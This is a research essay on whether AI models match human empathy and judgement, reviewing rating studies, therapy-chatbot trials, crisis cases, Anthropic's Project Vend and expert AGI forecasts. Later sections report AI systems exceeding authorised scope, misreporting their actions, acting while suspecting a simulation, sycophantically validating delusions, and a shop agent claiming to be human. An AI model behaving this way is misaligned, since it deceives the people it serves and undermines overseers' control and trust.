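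The reviewers used a standard checklist and judged the risk of bias moderate in nine studies and serious in six. Some studies used hand-picked questions, and in others a person had checked the AI's replies before anyone rated them. In all 15, the raters were onlookers, not the patients who had asked the questions. The reviewers still conclude that text-based AI is unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy. That conclusion is too strong, because onlookers can't tell how a reply affected the patient.

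The review also can't be used to estimate how fast models are improving, which a forecast needs. The studies of GPT-3.5 averaged 0.51 and those of GPT-4 averaged 1.03, but the difference could be due to chance, and each study compared its model with different people. A more recent review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found much the same overall pattern in eight studies of empathy.

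### Length, politeness and haste

ChatGPT's replies to the Reddit questions averaged 211 words, compared with 52 for the doctors. Length might explain part of the gap in empathy, since *Empathy AI in healthcare* found that length helps predict ratings of compassion. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of the doctors' replies, evaluators still preferred ChatGPT's 62% of the time, compared with 79% for all replies. The shortest replies in that quarter were about 62 words, so many were probably still much shorter than ChatGPT's.

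One study in Howcroft's review, on breast reconstruction, made the comparison fairer by asking ChatGPT for brief replies as well as full ones. Raters found the full replies more empathetic than the clinicians', but did not rate the brief ones significantly higher. The study was small, so it may have missed a difference. Similarly, in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, people felt less understood by an AI when it had to keep to a human's length and pace.

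Some rating scales also reward friendliness. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, 64 patients rated how "empathetic or friendly" each reply was, giving ChatGPT's replies an average of 4.18 out of 5 and the doctors' 2.70. A high score could therefore reflect friendliness, which doesn't require understanding the patient.

In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) had research assistants code the content of the doctors' and ChatGPT's replies to 65 of the questions from the study by Ayers and colleagues. The assistants didn't know chatbots were involved. ChatGPT did more to acknowledge feelings, reassure people and praise them for seeking help, all of which a polite writer can do with stock phrases. But it also scored higher for listening to the particular person, by 2.41 to 1.56 on a three-point scale, which politeness alone doesn't easily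 explain. The largest difference was in how hurried the replies seemed, with doctors scoring 2.42 and ChatGPT 1.11.

The care human writers take can greatly affect the result. In the first two experiments of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), five student assistants had written 40 replies each, and readers rated ChatGPT's replies 0.8 to 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale. The third experiment used replies from Ovsyannikova's crisis responders and hand-picked writers, and ChatGPT's lead fell to about 0.2 points. The situations and AI replies also differed, so better human writing may not fully explain the drop.

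Whether researchers should remove the effect of haste depends on what they want to know. If a hospital is choosing between a chatbot and a nurse with eleven other patients, the comparison should include the nurse's haste, because patients will get her hurried answers. A forecaster who wants to know whether machines have matched her skill should compare their answers with ones she had time to write.

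### The same words under two labels

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complex situation in their lives and then rate a reply to it. The researchers varied whether an AI or a human wrote the reply, and which of the two people believed had written it. AI replies made people feel more heard than human ones, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. When people were correctly told who wrote the reply, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and they felt equally heard by AI and humans. Other readers, who judged the replies separately, found that the AI kept to emotional support and avoided giving too many practical suggestions.

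Ruben and colleagues varied the labels in the same way. They asked 1,454 people to imagine being the patient, read one reply and rate its empathy from 1 to 5:

| Who wrote the reply | Readers told "physician" | Readers told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Changing the real author moved the score by about one point and changing the label moved it by about 0.3, so ChatGPT scored higher even when readers knew what it was. That result depends heavily on the quality of the human writing, and labels can reverse the order when that writing is better. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study of therapy transcripts in which the human ones scored higher for empathy once readers knew who had produced them.

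*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, so differences between human and AI wording could not affect the ratings. In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while another participant, or an AI, supposedly wrote back. People who thought a person had written the reply found it more empathetic and supportive than those who thought an AI had, and they reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The effect appeared with short and long replies, different delays and different models.

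The label effect in the first study was *d* = 0.34. By the same formula as before, someone who believed a human wrote the reply would rate it higher than someone who believed an AI did about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Dora Zhao repeated the study with a newer model and 272 participants in an unreviewed course project, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (2025), and found an effect of *d* = 0.47. Most people liked the replies under either label, with average ratings of 9.2 out of 10 for the human label and 8.5 for the AI label.

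According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, participants in Rubin's studies also said they would wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get a chatbot's at once. Someone awake on a hospital ward at 2 a.m. might choose differently.

People may rate advice lower when they are told AI helped write it, even if a person checked the draft. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers saw the same advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human with AI. They rated advice with either AI label equally, and lower than advice labelled as human. If hospitals use AI to draft messages for doctors to edit, as Ayers and colleagues suggest, patients could find the messages less warm when told about it. Ruben and colleagues think hospitals have a duty to tell patients anyway.

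### A prejudice, or a wish for someone's attention

The label effect might be a prejudice, since readers who mark down identical words are judging the author. The effect isn't limited to warmth. In the study of medical advice, the AI label also made the advice seem less reliable, and readers of the therapy transcripts gave the human ones more credit for factual correctness once they knew who wrote them. Some of this may be reasonable, because readers who can't check the facts have to rely on the source. If it is a prejudice, it may fade as people get used to chatbots. Cheryl Wakslak, one of the researchers on the study about feeling heard, said in Labroots (2024) that the effects may change. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite evidence that good experiences with AI reduce people's aversion to it.

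Alternatively, people may want a reply from someone who has chosen to attend to them, as Perry's work on effort suggests. In Rubin's studies, the label mattered most when a reply emphasised shared feeling and care. In Zhao's replication, the AI label clearly lowered ratings of feeling and caring, but its effect on ratings of understanding was smaller and not statistically significant. A general dislike of machines should have lowered all three ratings by similar amounts. Rubin and colleagues also found that people rated a reply as less empathetic when they suspected that its human writer had used AI.

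People also show a mild preference for human empathy when they can choose. Wenger and colleagues let participants pick a human or an AI reply for each situation, with truthful labels. In the first three experiments, people picked the human reply between 57% and 62% of the time, even though they rated the AI replies higher and thought the AI had put in more effort. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people value human empathy because it takes effort, unless they care more about how hard the effort was for the writer than about how much of it shows. In the second experiment, perceived effort did raise ratings of human replies more than ratings of AI ones.

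Tagesson and Stenseke, who expect attitudes to change, cite an experiment in which researchers told people that an AI had a caring motive, a manipulative one or none. Those who believed in the caring motive found the AI more empathetic. This shows that the penalty can shrink, but it shrank because people believed the AI cared about them, a belief they shouldn't need if the penalty comes from prejudice.

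To help separate the explanations, researchers could add a third label, telling some readers that a person had sent a stock reply without reading their message. If readers marked that reply down as much as a machine's, they would be missing the attention, and if they didn't, they would be objecting to the machine. For now, the evidence that people want attention seems somewhat stronger for comfort, while the lower marks for reliability look more like general distrust. More computing power may improve a model's words but can't make them come from a person. If people want human attention, the penalty will remain as models improve, but if they are prejudiced against machines, it could disappear without any improvement in the models.

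### What one written reply leaves out

Rating studies provide good evidence that people often perceive short written replies from language models as caring, and often as more caring than the replies humans wrote for comparison. This held when the raters were doctors, patients or members of the public, and in several studies when people read replies about their own troubles.

How caring a reply seems is weak evidence of whether it is right about the person who asked. The evaluators of the Reddit replies considered accuracy only as part of overall quality. ChatGPT told one questioner, who had swallowed a toothpick, that without symptoms it was "safe to assume" the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. All three evaluators preferred this to the doctor's reply and gave it 4.67 for quality. But swallowed toothpicks occasionally pierce the bowel, sometimes days later, so the assumption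 wasn't safe. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which used health professionals' difficult questions about medicines, ChatGPT's replies contained factual errors three to eight times as often as doctors' replies. Current models are far more accurate than those early ones, but ratings of warmth wouldn't measure that improvement.

Replies that challenge someone also earn little credit in these studies. Ovsyannikova and colleagues measured how responsive a reply was partly by whether it agreed with the person. If someone sends a friend a furious message about their sister and the friend asks what the sister would say, that reply might score lower on agreement, even if it saves the relationship with the sister.

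Readers can't rate silence, because they have only written replies to judge. Ruben and colleagues also left out replies that asked for more information, since those implied that the conversation continued. They would have excluded a nurse's reply that asked the man on the ward what he had been worrying about.

Few of the comparisons involve live conversation. In Howcroft's review, the closest to a spoken comparison is a trial at a hospital reception desk in China. Patients spoke, software turned their words into text for GPT-3.5, and they heard its answers as audio. But the raters scored written transcripts, so their scores could not reflect a nurse's kind tone of voice. A human supervisor could also block the AI's unsafe replies. In a study of live text chats, dermatologists expressed empathy more often than Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had not been instructed to be empathetic. Howcroft and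 colleagues found no study that compared a voice-enabled chatbot with clinicians. They suggest testing one in telephone consultations, which make up about a quarter of British GP appointments.

The label may also matter less in longer conversations. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an experiment in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited equally whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI. The benefit may have come from talking, which people don't do when they only read a single reply.

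In their last experiment, Wenger and colleagues came closer to how people look for comfort by asking 148 people to describe six situations from their own lives and choose a person or an AI to respond to each. Most of them came back within about a day to read one or two replies from the sources they had chosen. They rated each reply as soon as they had read it, so the ratings don't measure how long any comfort lasted.

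## Evidence from therapy, companionship and delegated work

Clinical trials of therapy chatbots follow people for weeks and measure whether they get better, which ratings of a single reply can't show. The chatbots must also handle whatever a distressed person says, as a nurse does.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

The first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot built on a large language model appeared in March 2025. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, which a Dartmouth College laboratory had trained on therapy dialogues prepared by experts. They recruited 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 used Therabot on their phones, with daily prompts, while the other 104 went on a waiting list.

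Participants with depression answered the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After eight weeks, scores had fallen by 7.9 points among Therabot users and by 4.2 points among people on the waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the users' improvement as a 51% reduction in symptoms. But people on the waiting list improved more than half as much, perhaps because people tend to volunteer for a trial when they feel especially bad. The chatbot itself accounted for about 3.7 points, which is still a worthwhile gain, though clinicians usually count a fall of five points as meaningful for one person. Anxiety and worries about weight also improved more among users.

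Dartmouth's researchers call the results comparable to good outpatient therapy. But no human therapist took part in the trial, so they were comparing their users with different patients in other studies. The participants had also volunteered by answering an advertisement, and about 60% had a university degree.

Staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, according to *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal from the National Elf Service. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff made one correction for roughly every 2,100 messages. That rate is low, but if a million people used Therabot in the same way, staff would have to make more than 120,000 corrections. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, said that no generative AI was ready to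 work fully autonomously in mental health.

A larger trial did include human therapists. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, Kai's users had improved more on anxiety than the students in group therapy, by 2.2 points on a 21-point scale. A second paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (2026), appears to describe the same trial and gives average scores for 977 students:

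| Group | Anxiety, before | Anxiety, after | Depression, before | Depression, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Waiting list | 7.5 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 8.9 |

Kai outperformed group therapy on anxiety, but group therapy did no better than waiting. Group therapy did help with depression, and Kai's lead over it there was not statistically significant. Israel's war with Iran in June 2025 took place during the trial, which may be why anxiety rose in both the group therapy and waiting groups. A chatbot has the advantage of being available during an air-raid alert, while group therapy meets only at scheduled times.

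The human therapists also had little time for each student. One psychologist led a group of about 20 for 90 minutes, or four and a half minutes per student, while Kai's users spent an average of 82 minutes a week with the chatbot. The comparison should be useful to a hospital that can only afford large groups, but it is weak evidence about whether Kai matches a therapist talking to one person. Licensed clinicians also reviewed conversations that the software flagged as risky.

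*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) compared AI with human therapists on a narrower part of the therapist's work. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) uses exercises to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Participants worked through nine weekly online modules, and most received a weekly written message about their homework. For some, OpenAI's models drafted the messages, and a psychologist checked them but never changed any. Others got messages from human therapists, most of them psychology students near the end of their training.

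The trial tested whether AI feedback was "non-inferior", meaning no worse than human feedback by more than an agreed margin, in this case 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.3 points on a 68-point scale of social anxiety. People who got AI feedback ended 1.15 points worse than those who got human feedback, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 points better to 5.9 points worse. Because 5.9 is more than 3.3, the trial didn't establish non-inferiority, but it gave no firm evidence that AI feedback was worse either. It stopped early, with 263 participants instead of the planned 480, and only 48 of the 88 people given each kind of feedback completed the final questionnaire.

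Even a clear tie between human and machine feedback would have been hard to interpret, because people who did the same modules without any feedback ended about one point better than those who received it. If human feedback adds nothing measurable to the exercises, machine feedback can match it without helping anyone. The exercises themselves seem to have worked very well, since people in the treatment groups ended almost 14 points below those on the waiting list.

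Half the people who received feedback had been misinformed about who wrote it. Before treatment, 74% of applicants thought human feedback would make the therapy more credible, but what people were told made no detectable difference to their symptoms. This is some reason to doubt that people get worse results from replies labelled as AI, even though they rate them lower. However, many participants didn't believe the label. By the end, those told that a human was writing put the chance that this was true at slightly under 50%.

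Other trials also suggest that much of the benefit comes from exercises. In McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues' *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (2024), people engaged with a chatbot from the company Limbic more than twice as much as with digital workbooks, but the chatbot was no more effective after six weeks. Woebot, an older chatbot whose designers wrote its replies in advance, reduced depression about as well as a clinician-led group in a trial described in *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms*, which pools results from trials of such chatbots, finds a moderate effect on depression (*d* = 0.40) but none on anxiety.

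A patient who recovers after talking to a chatbot may therefore have recovered because the chatbot got him to do the exercises. People on a year-long waiting list need that help. But the frightened man on the ward has no exercises to do, so the nurse can rely only on her understanding of him.

### People in crisis

Trials tend to exclude the people a bad reply could hurt most. Hlynsson and colleagues turned away anyone with a significant risk of suicide or severe depression, and Shoshani and colleagues excluded people with psychosis or acute suicidal thoughts. But anyone can use a general chatbot, usually without a clinician monitoring the conversation.

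Moore, Chancellor and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, tested how models such as GPT-4o respond to serious mental health conditions. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental illness. They also sometimes encouraged delusions, which the researchers attribute to sycophancy. Suppose a man says his neighbours are sending him messages through the radiators. A reply that sympathises and suggests ways to block the messages might sound caring, but it confirms a belief that is making him ill.

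Larger and newer models made these mistakes too, which is direct evidence against the assumption that more compute will fix the problem, although developers have since replaced those models. Moore and colleagues also argue that a therapist needs human qualities such as an identity and a stake in the relationship. Therabot's users nevertheless rated their trust and cooperation with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. Those ratings may not persuade people who think therapy requires a human, but one can object to a chatbot that encourages delusions without settling that question.

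In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a typical week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares amount to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The estimates don't show how many of those people the chatbot helped or harmed, or how many would have been in the same state without it.

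OpenAI also reported that an updated version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 92% of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, compared with 27% for the previous version. For suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose the conversations, wrote the standards and used automated graders, so independent researchers would need to confirm the gains. Clinicians who judged replies for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. But if even half of the improvement on psychosis and mania is real, a developer can change this behaviour quickly by training an existing model differently, without waiting for a much larger one.

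Single replies are also easier to get right than long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. That month, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued the company in California over his suicide. They allege ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies causing his death and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over deaths by suicide.

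These are allegations, and the lawsuits can't show how common such harm is, because people don't sue over conversations that go well. Both sides' accounts of the conversations could also be partly right, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and, an hour later, agree with someone that nobody else understands him. A nurse who did that would have failed him, even if she had recommended the helpline many times.

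### Companions

Some people talk to chatbots mainly for friendship or romance. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that one character had drawn him into an intense emotional relationship and contributed to his death. In November 2025 the company stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle.

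The Kai trial had more favourable results for lonely users, all of them adults under clinical supervision. The loneliest students wrote about 2,500 words a week to Kai, twice as many as the least lonely, and it reduced their anxiety more (by 2.9 points compared with 1.1). This seemed to be because they used it more. Shoshani and colleagues warn that people can become dependent on a chatbot and withdraw from others. Kai's designers tried to prevent this with exercises that drew users' attention to their relationships with people.

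Researchers at MIT and OpenAI found in a four-week trial that the people who used a chatbot most tended to be lonelier at the end. Participants chose how much to talk to it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it.

A good AI companion sometimes has to recognise that a user should stop chatting and call a relative or friend. It gets no credit for this when it is judged by ratings of warmth or by how much people use it.

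### A shopkeeper who couldn't say no

Social judgement also matters in work that doesn't involve comforting people. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text, while people did the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, but concludes that the company would not hire it.

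Some of Claudius's mistakes were errors of fact or arithmetic, such as telling customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Others were failures of social judgement. Employees talked it into giving discounts and into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. It had begun stocking the cubes after somebody asked for one. It also offered a special discount to Anthropic's staff, who were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius agreed and said it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. For a while it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

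An experienced shopkeeper would have realised that her customers were teasing her. Claudius either failed to detect this or complied anyway. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it comply too readily with requests. This is a form of the sycophancy that developers have seen in conversation, here in a business setting.

The shop became profitable in its second phase, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and had better tools for tracking stock and customers. It also had to follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic had added a second AI as chief executive to supervise Claudius, and discounts fell by about 80%. But the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused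 them.

Claudius was still easy to mislead. It was willing to fix a price in advance for a large delivery of onions until somebody mentioned that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, it offered an employee a job as a security guard at less than California's minimum wage. The Decoder summarised the second phase as showing that AI agents without strict guidelines are often too friendly and lack business sense. Anthropic had expected some of the first shop's problems to disappear as models became generally more intelligent, and that was at least partly right, though the tendency to please people improved less than the bookkeeping. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and rules together, so we can't tell from the profits how much the better models contributed.

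In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that it dealt with their requests in under two minutes instead of 11. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

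Klarna kept the assistant, and later that year said it was doing the work of 853 people. The two sets of statements are compatible if most chats are simple. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 customers in 100 want to know when a refund will arrive, and five are upset because a debt collector has contacted them by mistake. An assistant that satisfied everyone in the first group and no one in the second would satisfy 95% of customers. Human staff who satisfied 91 of the first group and four of the second would get the same score. The average wouldn't show the difference in how they handled the cases that called for judgement. Klarna hasn't published figures that would show whether this happened.

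### Recognising a limit and ignoring it

More capable systems have since failed to stay within their authority. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model didn't reliably keep to what it had been authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It sometimes carried on without asking for further instructions, and in some tests it didn't accurately report what it had done.

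Knowing when to stop and ask is a large part of situational judgement, but the tests alone don't show whether the model failed to recognise the limit or recognised it and carried on. In simulated security tests of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then did it anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have suspected that it was in a simulation.

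In those cases the model evidently had the relevant knowledge. Claudius, too, could explain what was wrong with its discounts. Psychologists warn that choosing the right answer on a written test doesn't guarantee acting on it, and these cases show the same gap in delegated work.

The models' judgement may have been at fault as well as their motivation. GPT-6 Astra's stated reasons included that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. A nurse who gave a patient a colleague's sleeping tablet for those reasons would know that she was stepping outside her role, but most people would call it poor judgement to think that this didn't matter. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what led to its action.

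Researchers could better distinguish these explanations by showing a model a record of its own actions in a fresh conversation and asking whether each was permitted. If it classified forbidden actions as permitted, it would lack the judgement. If it reliably classified them as forbidden but kept taking them, the problem would be its tendency to act against that judgement, though a hospital couldn't safely use the system in either case.

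Greater general ability may help a model notice a limit it would otherwise have missed, but it won't necessarily make the model respect that limit. Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests raise red flags* that the model had become better at persisting until a task was complete. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within scope. A weaker model might have given up before it reached the limit. As systems get better at overcoming obstacles, they need better judgement about which obstacles are there for a reason.

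### Why the field results don't give a rate

None of these trials or deployments measured how outcomes change with compute. Therabot's developers put more than 100,000 hours of human work into it, so its results depend heavily on expert labour. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (2026), by Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues at Limbic, reports that adding the company's clinical reasoning software to language models raised scores for therapeutic skill by 43% over the best model alone, and above those of licensed therapists. Limbic was testing its own product, and the scores rate sessions, not patients' recovery. But the gain came from software around the model, as did some of Claudius's improvement.

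To isolate compute, researchers would have to give similar patients chatbots that differed only in the compute behind them, with the same exercises and safeguards. Such a trial would need to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, the usual approximation is:

people per group ≈ 16 / *d*²

Detecting a difference of 0.3 requires about 180 people in each group. If a model trained with ten times as much compute improved patients' results by only 0.1, a trial would need 1,600 people per group to detect the improvement, plus extra to allow for dropouts. The total of 3,200 is about 15 times as many people as took part in the Therabot trial.

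The systems also change while researchers are studying them. Hlynsson and colleagues switched to a newer OpenAI model after the first weeks of their trial, so their result averages over two systems. Using the same model throughout a year-long trial would make the result easier to interpret, but the developer might no longer offer that model by the time the trial ended.

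## Expert forecasts and what would justify a date

Nobody has measured how much a tenfold increase in a chatbot's compute improves outcomes for the patients who talk to it, so people who want a date for machines matching human empathy tend to turn to surveys of experts. The two most recent large surveys give median dates between 2042 and 2098, depending on the question. Both cover empathy and situational judgement only by implication, as part of "every task" or "every occupation".

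### Dates for all work at once

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. In April and May 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a commercially available system counts as AGI if it does two things:

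- outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation;
- cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. People who quote "2050" usually leave out the 80%. A forecaster who held both median views would put the chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 50% by about 2057.

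Psychotherapists, social workers and hospital chaplains have mainly non-physical jobs, so a system that met this definition would need considerable social skill. But it could fail at a tenth of each job. If a counsellor does 50 kinds of task, the system could fail at five, and those might include recognising that a client who says he's fine is planning to kill himself. The definition may not cover the night nurse at all, because so much of nursing is physical. A footnote also describes the milestone differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A forecaster who compared the system with the best counsellor in the country might well give a later date than one who compared it with a counsellor at the 90th percentile.

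The definition also makes the date a prediction of what other panelists will believe. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this before, and had to reword its post *Introducing LEAP* after critics objected to how it reported a question about what share of the panel would later choose each of three scenarios. That share is not the same as the probability of each scenario.

The institute's questions about relationships and difficult decisions covered only AI's effects on people. Over the next 20 years, 58% of experts expect AI to make people better at difficult decisions, and 68% expect it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Neither answer is a forecast of what machines will be able to do. A machine could comfort people so well that they got out of practice at comforting one another. In an earlier round, the median expert expected 15% of adults to use AI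 for companionship or emotional support every day by 2030, and 30% by 2040. That is a forecast of demand, which could grow even if AI were a poor companion.

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. It collected answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the main results from 1,580 researchers. They put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and on every occupation being automated by 2098.

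The wording of these questions matters a great deal for empathy. In the 2023 round, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents to both questions were asked to ignore anything for which "being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury, and to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it. Suppose the man on the ward wants company from somebody who has chosen to sit with him. One respondent might call that an intrinsic human advantage and leave it out, while another might think it is the task itself and conclude that no machine could ever do it. Both would then give dates for "every task", and the average would mix their two meanings.

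In that round, AI Impacts also asked about 39 specific milestones, including folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and providing telephone banking services. None of their labels mentions empathy or comforting anyone. Respondents to the occupation question gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, but not for nurses or therapists. Each milestone got around 250 estimates, so AI Impacts could easily add one such as "discuss a worrying scan result as well as an experienced palliative-care nurse". The answers would still be opinions, but they would be about the skill in question.

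### How much the question changes the answer

| When AI Impacts asked | Even chance: every task | Even chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly. Yet the forecast dates for the two have always been more than fifty years apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. One difference between the questions is that people asked about occupations had to start by naming a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. This is a guess, but if many of them thought of nurses or priests, the later date may partly reflect doubts about machines' social skills.

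Forecast dates also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, some respondents gave the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do "every task", and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave the chance of this happening within 10, 20 or 50 years, and their answers implied 34 years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the task and occupation questions and showing how widely individuals differ. Pooling better reflects how uncertain researchers are about AI in general, but it can't show what they think about bedside manner in particular.

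The forecasts also depend on who answers. About 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted for the latest round replied, and AI Impacts thinks employees of the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less. In earlier rounds, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to do every task much sooner than those with one from North America. The respondents are also all AI researchers, who may be well placed to judge how fast models will improve. But to predict when a model will match a good nurse, they also need to know how far models are from doing so, and they have no special knowledge of what a good nurse does.

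Older surveys also produced widely varying answers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes two. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people working in AI when they expected high-level machine intelligence, and the median answer was 2040. Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of a leading AI association about superintelligence, and 67.5% of those who replied said it was more than 25 years away, while 25% said it would never happen. More recently, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews, in which 22% thought AGI already existed. They used a looser definition of AGI, the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 52% of them thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19%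 were sure that current methods were enough. The sample is small, but it gives little support to the view that more computing power will be enough.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, every group of experts has brought its forecasts forward in recent years, and none seems especially reliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the earlier dates reflect real progress or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The researchers' latest forecast for "every task" was about 18 years away when they made it, which fits both explanations.

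Experts can also be too cautious. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. In May, while the survey was still open, a model reached 3.1 hours. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. Results will show fairly soon who was right about software tasks. Nobody regularly measures empathy in a comparable way, so experts who are too optimistic or too cautious about it get no correction.

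### Social intelligence as a barrier

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, treated social intelligence as one of three barriers to automation, along with creativity and the ability to perceive and handle objects. With the help of AI researchers at a workshop, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine features in an American database of occupations. Four of the features described social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. The model gave telemarketers a 99% chance of being automatable, perhaps within a decade or two, and registered nurses a 0.9% chance.

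The nurses' figure comes from what experts in 2013 believed about a few dozen jobs, so it is less precise than it looks. Nobody had tested a machine on the social tasks. AI has since beaten champion debaters at persuasion in text, so persuasion, at least, was a much weaker barrier to automation than Frey and Osborne thought.

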